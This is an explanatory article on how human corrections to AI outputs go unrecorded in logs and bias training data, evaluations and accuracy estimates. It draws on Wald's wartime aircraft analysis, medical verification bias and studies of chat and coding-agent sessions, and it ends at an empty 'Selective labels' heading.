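# Unrecorded human corrections as a source of bias in AI feedback data

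## What it means for a human correction to go unrecorded

People who use AI systems often correct them, for example by rewriting a draft, dismissing an alert, deleting generated code, or restoring a post that a moderation system took down. A correction is any act in which a person replaces, edits, discards or reverses an AI output. It goes unrecorded when nothing in the system's stored data links it to the output it corrected.

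For example, a customer-service worker might ask an assistant to draft a reply to a complaint about a late refund. The draft promises the money in five days, but the company's policy is fourteen. The worker copies the draft into a mail program, corrects it there and sends it, so the customer gets an accurate letter. The assistant's database holds only the request, the draft and the time the draft was delivered. Because it contains no complaint or low rating, the worker would seem satisfied with the draft to anyone who read the record later.

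This problem has no established literature under its own name, so any account of it has to combine findings from separate research on user feedback, selective labels (outcomes observed only when an earlier decision went a certain way), alerts that doctors override, appeals against content moderation, and survivorship bias.

### From an output to the next model

The request and the draft go into the log, the stored record of a deployed system's use from which developers later take training and evaluation data. The worker corrects the draft in another program, so the log shows at most that someone copied the text. Some months later, a team wants examples of good replies. Reading every entry would take too long, so the team keeps those with no bad rating and no second attempt, including the refund draft. If the draft goes into a training set, the next model is trained to imitate its wrong refund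 period. If it becomes a reference answer in a test set, a newer model that states the policy correctly loses marks for disagreeing with it.

The same data can also enter training less directly. Developers tune many chat models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one. Developers use those choices to train a reward model, which predicts which outputs people will approve of, and then adjust the chat model so that its outputs score higher. The reward model scores far more outputs than people could read, so errors in its predictions can spread widely. Corrections are lost when developers infer approval from logs of ordinary use and count silence as approval, but not when paid raters make the comparisons, because the rater's choice is itself the record.

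### Four outcomes and three gaps

An output is right or wrong by the task's standard, and a person either accepts or overrules it. The counts below are invented and cover 100 drafts.

| | Person accepts | Person overrules |
|---|---|---|
| **AI output right** | Sound acceptance: 70 | Unneeded or mistaken correction: 5 |
| **AI output wrong** | Missed error: 10 | Right correction: 15 |

Any of these four outcomes may go unrecorded. A sound acceptance is logged if the worker presses "send" inside the assistant, but not if the worker pastes the text elsewhere. A missed error may surface weeks later, when the customer writes back, but it is logged only if someone connects the new complaint to the old draft. Corrections of either sort are logged when people make them in the assistant's window.

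The recording rate is the share of corrections that reach the log. Suppose it is 25% here, so that the log includes 5 of the 20 corrections. Then 95 drafts appear untouched, although people left only 80 alone. It also matters a great deal which five are recorded. If they are the five unneeded ones (small changes of tone, say, made on the spot), all 25 wrong drafts are among the 95 that look accepted. Every recorded correction is then of a draft that was fine, and a developer working from the log would conclude that users are fussy.

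In the cases so far, the log keeps the AI's output and lacks only the correction. Sometimes the whole case is missing. A worker who has had three bad answers about tax stops asking about tax, so the log contains fewer tax questions. Similarly, a coding tool that stores only the suggestions people kept has no record of the others. In other cases, the correction is recorded but nothing shows whether it was right, a problem that better logging alone would not fix. For example, a hospital system may record an override, meaning a correction in which a person decides against an AI recommendation or alert. If a doctor dismissed a drug alert, the entry alone does not show whether the drug was safe for that patient.

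These gaps need different fixes. Recovering a missing correction requires linking the draft to what the person finally did. Accounting for missing cases requires information from outside the log. When it is unclear whether a correction was right, someone competent has to check it. Checking only the cases that look suspicious introduces verification bias, which distorts measured accuracy.

### Kinds of missing data

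Selection bias is error that arises when the cases someone observes differ systematically from the cases of interest. Whether missing data cause this bias depends on why they are missing. Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data, and a household survey on income can illustrate all of them.

If rain ruins a sack of completed forms, the data are missing completely at random. The analyst has fewer forms, but the surviving ones resemble those that were ruined. If young people return fewer forms, but among people of the same age returning the form has nothing to do with income, the data are missing at random given age, a known feature. The analyst can repair this by giving each young person's reply more weight. If people leave the income line blank because their income is high, the data are missing not at random. Weighting by known features cannot repair this, because the absence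 depends on the missing income itself, even after the analyst allows for age and everything else on the form.

Many corrections plausibly go unrecorded because the output was so bad. A user who spots a wrong date may fix it in the assistant's window, where the edit is logged, but a user given a hopeless draft may close the window and write the letter from scratch. Where people behave this way, corrections to worse outputs are less likely to be logged.

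Unrecorded corrections are also harder to notice than missing survey answers. A skipped income question leaves a visible blank, but an entry that has lost its correction looks just like an acceptance. Even random loss therefore distorts the data when it removes the correction and leaves the output in place, whereas a crash that wiped out an hour of complete entries would mostly just shrink the data.

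A result in *Lost in the Funnel* (2026), a paper on ranking and decision systems, makes it possible to put numbers on the difference between a repairable and an unrepairable loss. It splits the average error among cases that survive a selection step into three terms:

average error among survivors = average error among all cases + effect of a changed mix of cases + effect of selection within each group

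In a hypothetical set of 1,000 drafts, half are routine and half are technical. Of the routine drafts, 10% are wrong, and of the technical ones, 30%, which makes 20% overall. Users throw out 20 of the 50 wrong routine drafts and 100 of the 150 wrong technical drafts, and keep everything else. That leaves 880 drafts, of which 80, or 9.1%, are wrong. Of the 10.9-point drop, 0.9 points come from technical drafts making up a smaller share of the total, and 10 points come from users removing wrong drafts within each type. An analyst who has only the surviving drafts can reweight them to the original half-and-half mix, but this only raises the estimate from 9.1% to 9.4%, because nearly all of the distortion is within each type, where the analyst has no feature to weight by.

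### Wald's aircraft

Survivorship bias is selection bias from studying only the cases that passed some filter. In finance, for example, researchers who measure fund performance using only surviving funds leave out those that closed, usually after doing badly. *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* (2026) cites an estimate that this overstates mutual fund returns by 1–2% a year. It also cites Mark Carhart's 1997 finding, arguably more worrying, that the tendency of good funds to keep doing well largely disappears after correction for the bias. The bias had therefore produced much of this apparent pattern, as well as raising the average.

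The best-known case comes from the Second World War, when Abraham Wald, a mathematician at Columbia University, worked on problems for the US military as part of the Statistical Research Group. Around 1943 he wrote eight memoranda on damage to aircraft, which the Center for Naval Analyses reprinted as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980). Marc Mangel and Francisco Samaniego published an analysis in 1984 that made the work easier to read.

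Wald knew how many planes were sent out and how many hits each returning plane had taken, but not how many hits the lost planes had taken. In his first worked example, 400 planes leave and 380 return: 320 with no hits, 32 with one, 20 with two, 4 with three, 2 with four and 2 with five. The goal is to estimate how likely a single hit is to bring a plane down.

Wald assumes that enemy fire caused every loss, that the sample is large enough to ignore chance, and, to begin with, that earlier hits do not weaken a plane. Call the chance of surviving any one hit *q*. Now imagine that the enemy fires dummy bullets, which mark a plane without harming it. Some share of the fleet would come home with exactly two marks. With real bullets, only a fraction *q*² of those planes come home. Dividing the observed share of two-hit planes by *q*² therefore recovers the share that would have carried two marks.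 The same works for every other number of hits, and the recovered shares must add up to the share of all planes that took any hit, which is 20%:

0.08/*q* + 0.05/*q*² + 0.01/*q*³ + 0.005/*q*⁴ + 0.005/*q*⁵ = 0.20

The solution is *q* = 0.851, so each hit has about a 15% chance of downing the plane. About 12 of the 20 lost planes therefore went down on their first hit, although nobody had examined any of them.

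Dropping the convenient assumption makes the estimate less precise. In a later example, Wald lets the chance of surviving each further hit fall to between 0.8 and 0.9 times the chance for the hit before. The estimated chance of survival is then between 84% and 97% for one hit, and between 9% and 15% for five. *Gone with the Planes* (Fe, 2022) treats this as an early form of what econometricians now call partial identification, in which data and assumptions together bound a quantity without determining its exact value.

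In the fifth memorandum, Wald considers the parts of the plane, again using figures he calls hypothetical. Of 400 planes, 359 return with 202 hits between them, and a hit anywhere has a 15% chance of being fatal.

| Part | Share of surface area | Share of hits on returning planes | Estimated chance that one hit downs the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 27% | 19% | 39% |
| Fuselage | 35% | 39% | 5% |
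| Fuel system | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Other parts | 23% | 27% | 2% |

If shots land in proportion to area, engines should have taken 27% of the hits. They account for only 19% of the hits on returning planes because some planes hit in the engine did not return. Wald estimates the chance of surviving an engine hit by dividing the observed share (0.193) by the expected share (0.269) and multiplying by the overall survival chance of 0.85, which gives 0.61.

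This analysis depends on knowing where the shots landed, which Wald proves cannot be determined from the returning planes alone. Suppose a plane has two areas and every hit on the returning planes is in one of them. The data fit equally well whether the enemy never hits the other area or every hit there is fatal. Wald therefore uses outside information, either the known spread of the guns or a trial with dummy bullets. According to the publisher's notice for Wald (1980), analysts later applied the methodology to data from the Korean and Vietnam wars.

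In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman found very little evidence for the popular story, in which officers are about to armour the fuselage, where they see the most holes, and Wald tells them to armour the engines instead. Wald's memoranda are severely technical, and the memoir of W. Allen Wallis, who directed the group, touches on aircraft vulnerability twice without mentioning Wald. Casselman softens the verdict in a postscript, because Wallis had also written a short rejoinder that does name Wald. In the passage, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians Survivorship Bias and Sequential Analysis* (2020), Wallis recalls that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits on returning planes, and that Wald assumed "on good evidence" that hits fell evenly over the aircraft. If Wallis remembered correctly after nearly forty years, the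 military probably was inclined to make the mistake, but the confrontation remains undocumented. In his closing comments, Wald notes only that the results could guide the placing of armour.

The analogy with AI outputs fits best where rejected outputs disappear. Judging a coding assistant by the AI-written code in a company's repository is like inspecting only the aircraft that returned, since programmers deleted the worst suggestions before anyone saved them. Wald's two-area puzzle also applies. If a log contains no corrections to answers about tax, the answers may be good, or people may have corrected bad ones elsewhere, and more entries from the same log will not settle which. Thimmisetty, Tiwari and colleagues (2021) make a related argument in *Log2NS* about network traffic logs, which record only what occurred during a limited period. Like Wald, they draw on information from outside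 the data, pairing the log with a formal model of the firewall that can establish whether traffic that never appeared is possible at all.

The AI case is harder than Wald's in at least two ways. Wald knew that 20 of his 400 planes had not returned, but a log that stores every delivered draft and no corrections gives no sign that anything is missing, as if all 400 had come back. People also overrule outputs that were right, so a discarded draft is weaker evidence of a fault than a missing bomber is of a fatal hit.

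Unlike the lost bombers, which nobody could examine, a corrected output often still exists, along with its correction. The worker's final letter is in the company's sent mail, and the first draft is in the assistant's log. Anyone with permission to read both can compare them and see that the worker changed five days to fourteen.

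## How corrections go missing in chat assistants and coding agents

A chat assistant's log usually holds what the user typed, what the model answered and which buttons the user pressed. It records a correction only if the user complains in a later message, rewrites the answer inside the product or presses something like a thumbs-down button. People seldom press the button. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of use of a coding assistant inside Google. The 372 developers in the sample sent about 36,000 messages and rated an answer about 200 times, or on 0.6% of turns. A language model classed about 7% of the messages as negative in tone and 1% as positive, so more than nine turns in ten had no sign either way. For chat assistants in general, *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that 1–3% of users give thumbs-up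 or thumbs-down feedback.

### Five routes out of the log

The simplest way for a correction to go missing is for the user to leave without making it. Someone asks for a spreadsheet formula, gets an error when they try it, and does the sums by hand. The log ends with the assistant's answer, just as it would if the formula had worked. It is slightly more informative when a user stops using the assistant altogether. Nam and colleagues found that developers whose messages had been more negative over four weeks were a little less likely to use the assistant in the next four, but the correlation was only 0.15.

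Some people who get a bad answer ask again elsewhere. If they paste the question into a rival's assistant, the first company's log ends without a correction, and the second company's log doesn't show that another model has already failed at the question. If they open a new conversation in the same product, both attempts are in one log. But unless an analyst matches them by user and subject, the first looks like a finished conversation and the second like a new request.

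When people edit outside the product, like the customer-service worker with the refund letter, the log keeps the uncorrected draft and perhaps a note that they copied it. Programmers' edits are easier to trace because version control keeps every change they save. Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, used this history to study only the statements that make a program write diagnostic messages as it runs. They looked at pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes that a project's maintainers review and then merge or close. People made 72.5% of the later modifications to such statements written by coding agents. Yet only 5.8% of the agents' pull requests that touched diagnostic messages drew any review comment about them, compared with 6.0% of those written by people. Anyone who read the review discussion but not the later changes would miss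 most of this work.

Deletions can leave even less of a record. A programmer might read a function that an agent has just written and delete it before saving. The session transcript still contains the function but doesn't show that it was deleted, and the project's saved code has no record of the function or its deletion.

Finally, the user may never notice the error. A student who believes a wrong date for a treaty leaves the same log entry as a student who recognises the mistake and looks the date up in a book, but only the second has made an unrecorded correction. A developer with access to the second student's essay could recover the correction, because the essay contains the right date. The first student made no correction for better logging to capture, so somebody would have to check the assistant's answer afresh.

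### Failures that users did not mention

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to count the failures that users don't complain about. They used WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, which people shared in return for free access. They excluded immediate refusals and conversations tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, then drew 100,000 English conversations and had AI models label them.

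To label the conversations, three models first tagged each one for 63 small signals, such as a factual error by the AI or a user repeating a request. Claude Opus 4.6 then read a short report of those tags, but not the conversation itself, and decided whether something had failed. It labelled a failure visible if the user had noticed and reacted, and invisible if the user "did not catch it or react to it". A mixed conversation contained both.

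Of the 100,000 conversations, 62,557 had a failure. The failures were invisible in 49,368 of these (79%), visible in 7,632 (12%) and mixed in 5,557 (9%). A company that waited for complaints would have missed most of the failures the models found.

Because of the "or" in the definition, a user who spotted a bad formula and fixed it in the spreadsheet gets the same label as one who sent the bad figures to a client. Potts and Sudhof also sort failures into types, but these only partly separate corrected errors from missed ones. In the type they call the confidence trap, the AI confidently states something false and the user accepts it, which sounds like an error nobody caught. In the most common type, the walkaway, the conversation stops before the user's goal is met, and the user may have believed the answer, fixed it or given up. The 79% therefore combines unrecorded corrections, missed errors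 and abandoned goals in unknown proportions.

The share of failures that are invisible also depends on how long people talk. In 63% of the sampled conversations, the user sent only one message, so they had no later message in which to object. In conversations with several turns, 50% of failures were invisible. That figure seems the better guide to products where people usually continue after the first answer.

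Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to two Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) and two OpenAI models (GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4) to test whether newer models fail in the same way. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10% for the newer models. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, but that was almost guaranteed because no user saw or replied to the new answers. Opus 4.6 graded its own answers in a quarter of the cases.

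It is hard to say how far the labels can be trusted. In a test on 10,000 conversations, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of the failure labels when both read the same reports of tags, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure that discounts chance agreement) of 0.84. When they read the conversations directly, agreement fell to 86% and kappa to 0.62. Agreement on the tags themselves was lower still, with a kappa of 0.49 for whether the AI had made a factual error. These figures measure how consistent the models are with each other, and two models can make the same mistake. The main gap would remain even with perfect labels, because WildChat ends with the last message and nobody can look up what a silent user did next.

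### Linking coding sessions to saved code

Visible failures were most over-represented in conversations about software development. Potts and Sudhof attribute this to expert users who can spot mistakes and tend to object to them. Programming is also useful for studying missing corrections because programmers save their work in commits, which are dated records of changes to a project. Commits show what happened to the agent's code after the conversation.

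*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset that links developers' sessions with coding agents to the resulting commits. The sessions come from public projects whose developers installed a tool from Entire.io and opted in to having it store their sessions alongside the commits. Version 2, from September 2026, contains almost 18,000 sessions from 707 projects.

Baumann and colleagues trace the code by replaying every edit the agent made, in order, and tagging each line as the agent's or as already present. They then compare the result with the commit. Suppose an agent writes 100 lines and replaces eight of them after the developer complains. The developer later deletes thirty more in an editor without telling the agent. The transcript contains the complaint and the eight replacements, but the thirty deletions show up only in the comparison with the commit.

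The invented numbers are close to the real ones. In the table, the agent wrote some of the committed code but less than 99% in collaborative sessions, and practically all of it in "vibe coding" sessions. Baumann and colleagues give no figure for code that people overwrote, so the last row is what remains after the other three.

| What happened to agent-written code | All | Collaborative | Vibe coding |
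|---|---|---|---|
| Survived into the commit | 59.4% | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| Agent overwrote it | 8.1% | 9.3% | 6.2% |
| Person deleted it | 29.8% | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| Person overwrote it | 2.7% | 3.1% | 2.1% |

People deleted or overwrote nearly a third of what the agents wrote. Some of them will also have complained in the chat, so a chat log would include some of these corrections, but it would be impossible to tell from the log alone how many were missing.

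These figures depend on the version of the paper. In version 1, from April 2026, survival was 44.3%. Between that version and the later one, the number of projects grew from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. Agents may have improved in those months, but the people and tools in the sample changed too. The breakdown uses only the 47.7% of sessions in which Baumann and colleagues could match lines to a session unambiguously.

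Developers often correct agents in the conversation. In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%, while WildChat's users visibly reacted to a failure in about 13% of whole conversations. A language model classified the SWE-chat messages and matched human judgement on whether a message was pushback in 79 of 100 test cases. Its instructions counted changes of mind ("on second thought, skip the tests") as pushback, so the 45.7% is not a rate of agent error, but it does show that many corrections reach the log when people work with an agent over many turns.

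Code that survives can still be flawed. Baumann and colleagues scanned each project before and after every commit with Semgrep, a program that looks for known security weaknesses. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 flagged weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for collaborative commits and 0.12 for commits people wrote alone. This comparison is rough, because a third of all the flags came from one rule about automated build settings. Still, the sessions in which people kept the most agent code also had the most flags per line. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that the survival rate may be higher because developers looked less closely. If so, some of the 65.0% consists of errors nobody caught, and a dataset that treated survival as approval would include them as good examples.

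### Discarded code and wrong code

Treating every deletion as proof of a mistake would also be hasty. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions by hand and found that in 92 of them the code did not come back in any form, so most were real discards rather than lines moved to another file. But this does not show why the developers discarded the code. A developer may drop working code because the plan changed, a colleague solved the problem first, or the code was an experiment from the start.

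Rejected pull requests give some idea of how common such reasons are. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 that coding agents had submitted and maintainers had rejected. In 35.7%, the agent had clearly failed, as when tests broke or a reviewer wrote that the change did not work. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplication or long inactivity. For the remaining 33.1%, they could find no visible reason. The agent was therefore at fault in 35.7% to 68.8% of the rejections, depending on how many of the unexplained ones were its fault. As with Wald's later estimates, the data give a range, and getting a single number requires a further assumption.

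The unexplained share is probably larger in general, because Peralta and colleagues excluded pull requests that no person had commented on. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, did not apply that filter and found no feedback on the reason for 67.9% of 654 rejections. Here too, programmers often gave no reason for rejecting people's work either. The share was 62.4% for people's pull requests and 69.0% for agents'. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, studied only bug fixes. Of 306 rejections, they attributed 17 to an incorrect fix and 53 to automatic closure after a period without activity, and could assign no clear reason to 151. All three teams sampled from the same public collection of pull requests, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent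 samples would be.

In these cases the log records the correction, or at least the rejection, but not the reason for it. Training a model to avoid everything in a rejected pull request would teach it to avoid a good deal of sound code. Merged pull requests can instead overstate the quality of an agent's work. In 28 of the 364 that Peralta and colleagues inspected (7.7%), reviewers had added their own changes before merging, so a log that records only the merge would attribute those changes to the agent.

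### Sessions that never entered the data

SWE-chat is subject to survivorship bias, the problem Wald faced. The tool publishes a session's transcript along with a commit, so if a developer discards all of the agent's work and commits nothing, the session never enters the dataset. Baumann and colleagues point out that this probably makes agents look more successful than they are, and they calculate how large the effect could be.

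They start from ratings of success between 0 and 100, which a language model gave to each captured session. The mean was 73.2. Now let *a* be the share of all sessions, captured or not, that developers abandoned without a trace, and suppose that each of these deserves a zero:

mean over all sessions = (1 − *a*) × 73.2 + *a* × 0

The mean falls to 65.9 if *a* is 10%, to 58.6 if it is 20%, and to 51.2 if it is 30%. Since the dataset has almost 18,000 sessions, 10% would mean about 2,000 missing sessions and 30% about 7,700.

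Zero is a harsh score for every missing session, since some developers must have left after learning what they needed or because the task had become pointless. If missing sessions made up 20% of all sessions and deserved an average score of 30, the mean would fall to 64.6 rather than 58.6. The dataset doesn't establish the share or the score, so the calculation shows how sensitive the mean is to missing sessions, but not how wrong it is. The ratings are also imprecise. When two people scored the same 90 sessions, their intraclass correlation, which would be 1 for identical scores, was 0.50.

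The calculation covers only missing sessions. In a captured session that ended in a commit, the rating model could still give a high rating to work containing an error the developer had overlooked, because it based the rating on the conversation, a summary of the agent's actions and the commit information.

### Corrections that developers typed

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied recorded corrections, specifically the objections that developers put into words. Their 20,574 sessions come from 1,639 projects. About 14,800 were chat histories that developers had exported with the SpecStory tool, and the other 5,785 came from version 1 of SWE-chat, so the two studies share some data.

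A language model read each session and picked out episodes where the agent departed from what the developer asked for or meant. An episode counted only if the developer corrected the agent or pushed back in the conversation. A second pass discarded nearly half the candidates as poorly supported, leaving 16,118. Two experts read 200 of those and judged 93% genuine.

Only 1,504 of the episodes (9.33%) ended in a visible resolution. Tang and colleagues class the outcome of the rest as unknown, noting that developers are more likely to report a failure than to confirm that something now works. Of the 1,504 resolutions, 91.49% came after explicit correction by the user, while the agent corrected itself in 2.99% and the developer took over in 5.52%. The 91.49% figure is less striking than it sounds because the selection already favoured episodes with pushback. The takeover figure is probably too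 low, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, because they could count a takeover only when the developer mentioned it in a message to the agent.

The paper does not cover "silently rejecting output or editing code directly", and it warns that the resulting loss is uneven. People tend to protest when an agent ignores an instruction or does more than they asked, but may fix a small coding error themselves without comment. In the paper's counts, violated instructions appear in 38% of episodes and faulty code in 18%. Some of that gap may reflect which errors developers choose to mention. If the chance of a complaint depends on the kind of error, and the kinds of unmentioned errors are unknown, the corrections are missing not at random.

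The same transcripts are now used to test new agents, so corrections missing from the transcripts are also missing from the tests. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) use language models to infer from a recorded session what the user wanted, and then to play that user while a different agent attempts the work. They acknowledge in their limitations that this assumes the user acts only through the conversation and accepted any outcome without a recorded objection. The simulated user also ignores anything for which the recording has no evidence. If the original agent misnamed a file and the developer renamed it by hand, a new agent could repeat the mistake without the simulated user objecting, and an agent that chose the right name would get no credit for it.

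## How missing corrections distort measured accuracy

The simplest way to estimate an AI system's accuracy from its log is to count outputs that people corrected or complained about as wrong and all others as right. This estimate depends on how often the AI is wrong, how many of its errors people correct, and how many of those corrections the log records.

Let *e* be the true error rate, *c* the share of errors that people correct, and *r* the share of those right corrections that reach the log. Then:

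logged error rate = *e* × *c* × *r*

Suppose an AI drafts 10,000 replies and 1,000 of them are wrong. The company's reviewers correct 600 of the wrong drafts. They make 150 of these corrections inside the assistant, where they are logged, and the other 450 in a mail program, where they are not. The error rate calculated from the log is then 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.25, or 1.5%.

| What someone measures | Errors | Outputs | Error rate |
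|---|---|---|---|
| The AI alone | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10% |
| The AI with its reviewers | 400 | 10,000 | 4% |
| The log, with silence counted as success | 150 | 10,000 | 1.5% |
| A perfect check after corrected drafts drop out | 400 | 9,400 | 4.3% |

The 4% figure is based, for now, on the assumption that reviewers never introduce errors into good drafts. Reviewers fixed all 150 logged errors before they reached customers, while the 400 wrong letters that did go out all count as successes.

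The 4.3% figure applies to a system that stores only the drafts people kept. The 600 corrected drafts are missing, so an expert who reads every remaining draft and makes no mistakes finds 400 errors among 9,400. The measured error rate is *e*(1 − *c*)/(1 − *ec*), which no longer depends on the recording rate.

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two faults in data that help explain the difference. Measurement error means that a case has the wrong label, as when a bad draft is logged as a success. Selective labels occur when an earlier decision leaves some cases without an outcome in the data. Careful rereading corrects the measurement error in this example because all 1,000 wrong drafts are still in the log, but it can't help with drafts that the system threw away.

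### Why the reviewers seem to add nothing

A manager who thinks the AI's own error rate is 1.5% will conclude that the reviewers prevent at most 150 wrong letters in 10,000, which may not be enough to justify their salaries. But without the reviewers, the number of wrong letters would rise from 400 to 1,000.

More data can make the mistake worse. Suppose the company also samples the letters it sent and correctly finds that 4% are wrong. Compared with the log's 1.5%, this suggests that the reviewers more than double the error rate. If the company instead uses the 4.3% from the surviving drafts, the reviewers seem to lower the error rate by about 0.3 percentage points, when they actually lower it by six.

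These comparisons go wrong because they treat a figure shaped by the reviewers' work as if it described the AI alone. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, a commentary on statistical work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, explains why people deciding alone, people deciding with AI help and AI deciding alone need separate evaluation. An analyst can run an AI on old cases and see what it would have recommended, but cannot find out what a loan officer who had seen the AI's advice would have decided without it. The drafting example is easier than most because the AI's drafts are already in the log, so an analyst can measure the AI alone just by checking a sample of them afresh.

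### When people overrule right outputs

People also change drafts that were fine. Let *w* be the share of right outputs that people overrule and *s* the share of those mistaken or unneeded corrections that reach the log. The formula gains a second term:

logged error rate = *e* × *c* × *r* + (1 − *e*) × *w* × *s*

If the reviewers change 180 of the 9,000 correct drafts and make half of those changes inside the assistant, the log gains 90 corrections, and its error rate rises from 1.5% to 2.4%. This is closer to the true 10%, but only because 90 correct drafts now count as errors. Of the letters customers receive, 4% are still wrong if the reviewers only adjusted the tone, and 5.8% are wrong if every change introduced a mistake.

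Epidemiologists use an equation of the same form to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade other models' outputs. Call the true rate *θ*, the share of real cases that the test catches *q*₁ (its sensitivity), and the share of healthy cases that it clears *q*₀ (its specificity). The test then comes out positive at the rate

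*p* = *q*₁*θ* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − *θ*)

Solving for *θ* gives an estimator that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1)/(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

The log in the example works like a test for errors with a sensitivity of 15% (150 of 1,000) and a specificity of 99% (8,910 of 9,000). With these values and the logged error rate of 2.4%, the formula gives the true rate of 10%. But because the sensitivity is so low, small mistakes in the inputs change the estimate a lot. An analyst who assumed a specificity of 98.5% would get 6.7%, and one who assumed 99.5% would get 13.1%.

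If the log shows no errors, the formula is useless. With no false alarms, it returns zero for any sensitivity above zero, and if the sensitivity is also zero, it becomes zero divided by zero. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) gives an example from tests of an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The automatic check that decides whether the agent passes found no failures in a batch of 100 generated test conversations, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects.

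The cause was partly clerical. The check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. A language model also graded each conversation and noted a suspected bug in 125 out of a set of 220, but the check did not use its notes. No human correction went missing here, but the case is a warning about logs in general, because a problem can be recorded in the data without affecting the reported figure.

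### A better model that looks worse

A biased error rate might still be good enough for choosing between two models if the bias is the same for both. Suppose the first model gets 1,000 of its 10,000 replies wrong, and a second model gets 800 of 10,000 wrong. If the log records 15% of each model's errors, the measured error rates are 1.5% and 1.2%, which still rank the models correctly.

Now suppose the log captures 320 of the second model's 800 errors.

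| | True error rate | Share of errors in the log | Logged error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 10% | 15% | 1.5% |
| Second model | 8% | 40% | 3.2% |

The better model now looks more than twice as bad as the other. It would look worse at any capture share above 18.75%, since 18.75% of 800 is 150. A gap of that size could easily arise if the second model ran in a product with a built-in editor and the first in one where people copy the text out.

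The kinds of mistakes a model makes can also distort its measured accuracy. A reviewer is more likely to catch a wrong refund period of 500 days than a wrong one of five days. A model that makes plausible mistakes therefore gets a lower logged error rate than one that makes as many obvious mistakes, even though the plausible ones are more likely to reach customers.

Comparisons over time have the same weakness. If the company adds an editor and the recording rate for the first model rises from 25% to 50%, the logged error rate doubles to 3% even though the quality of the drafts hasn't changed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which includes an analysis of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Anthropic's Claude, warns against comparing absolute rates in such data with rates in general traffic, but treats trends within the ratings as informative. Relying on those trends seems fair as long as roughly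 the same kinds of people keep rating, for roughly the same reasons.

### Verification bias

Medical researchers ran into a version of this problem decades ago, when they tried to measure how well diagnostic tests work. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* uses a standard example, prostate cancer screening. A blood test measures prostate-specific antigen (PSA), and doctors recommend a biopsy only if the level is above a threshold. They therefore learn little about cancers in men whose level is below it.

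In a hypothetical group of 1,000 men, 100 have cancer. The blood test is positive for 60 of those 100 and for 90 of the 900 healthy men. Doctors biopsy all 150 men with a positive result, but only 85 of the 850 with a negative one.

| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Positive test, biopsied | 60 | 90 |
| Negative test, biopsied | 4 | 81 |
| Negative test, not biopsied | 36 | 729 |

Among the men who had a biopsy, the test appears to catch 60 of 64 cancers, or 94%, but its true sensitivity is 60%. It appears to clear only 81 of 171 healthy men, or 47%, although its true specificity is 90%. As *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains, checking mainly the positive results makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low.

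In 1983, Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction that applies the cancer rate among biopsied men with negative tests, 4 in 85, to all 850 men with negative tests. That gives 40 missed cancers and recovers the true sensitivity of 60% and specificity of 90%. The method assumes that, among men with the same test result, doctors chose whom to biopsy in a way unrelated to cancer. If they picked men with worrying symptoms instead, they might find cancer in 10 of the 85. The method would then put 100 cancers among the men with negative tests and estimate the sensitivity at 37.5%. In *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) point out that researchers cannot test this assumption with the data they have, because the information they would need is missing.

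Even when the assumption holds, the estimate is based on very few cases. If the biopsied sample had happened to contain three cancers instead of four, the estimated sensitivity would be 67%, and with five it would be 55%.

A user's complaint suggests an error in an AI system's output, much as a positive test suggests a disease. A company that asks experts to check only the outputs that drew complaints can learn how many complaints were justified, but nothing about errors in the other outputs.

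A study of elbow injuries, reanalysed by de Groot and colleagues, is probably the nearest medical parallel to counting silence as success. The study tested whether patients who can straighten their arm can safely go without an X-ray. The researchers planned X-rays for patients who could not straighten it and follow-up phone calls for those who could. They counted an elbow as having no significant fracture unless the patient's answers on the phone met set criteria for coming back. However, 181 patients who could straighten their arm got an X-ray anyway. When de Groot and colleagues used those patients to correct the results, the estimated chance that a patient who could straighten their arm had no fracture fell below the 97% required for safe use. The correction assumes that those 181 were typical of everyone who could straighten their arm.

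### Selective labels

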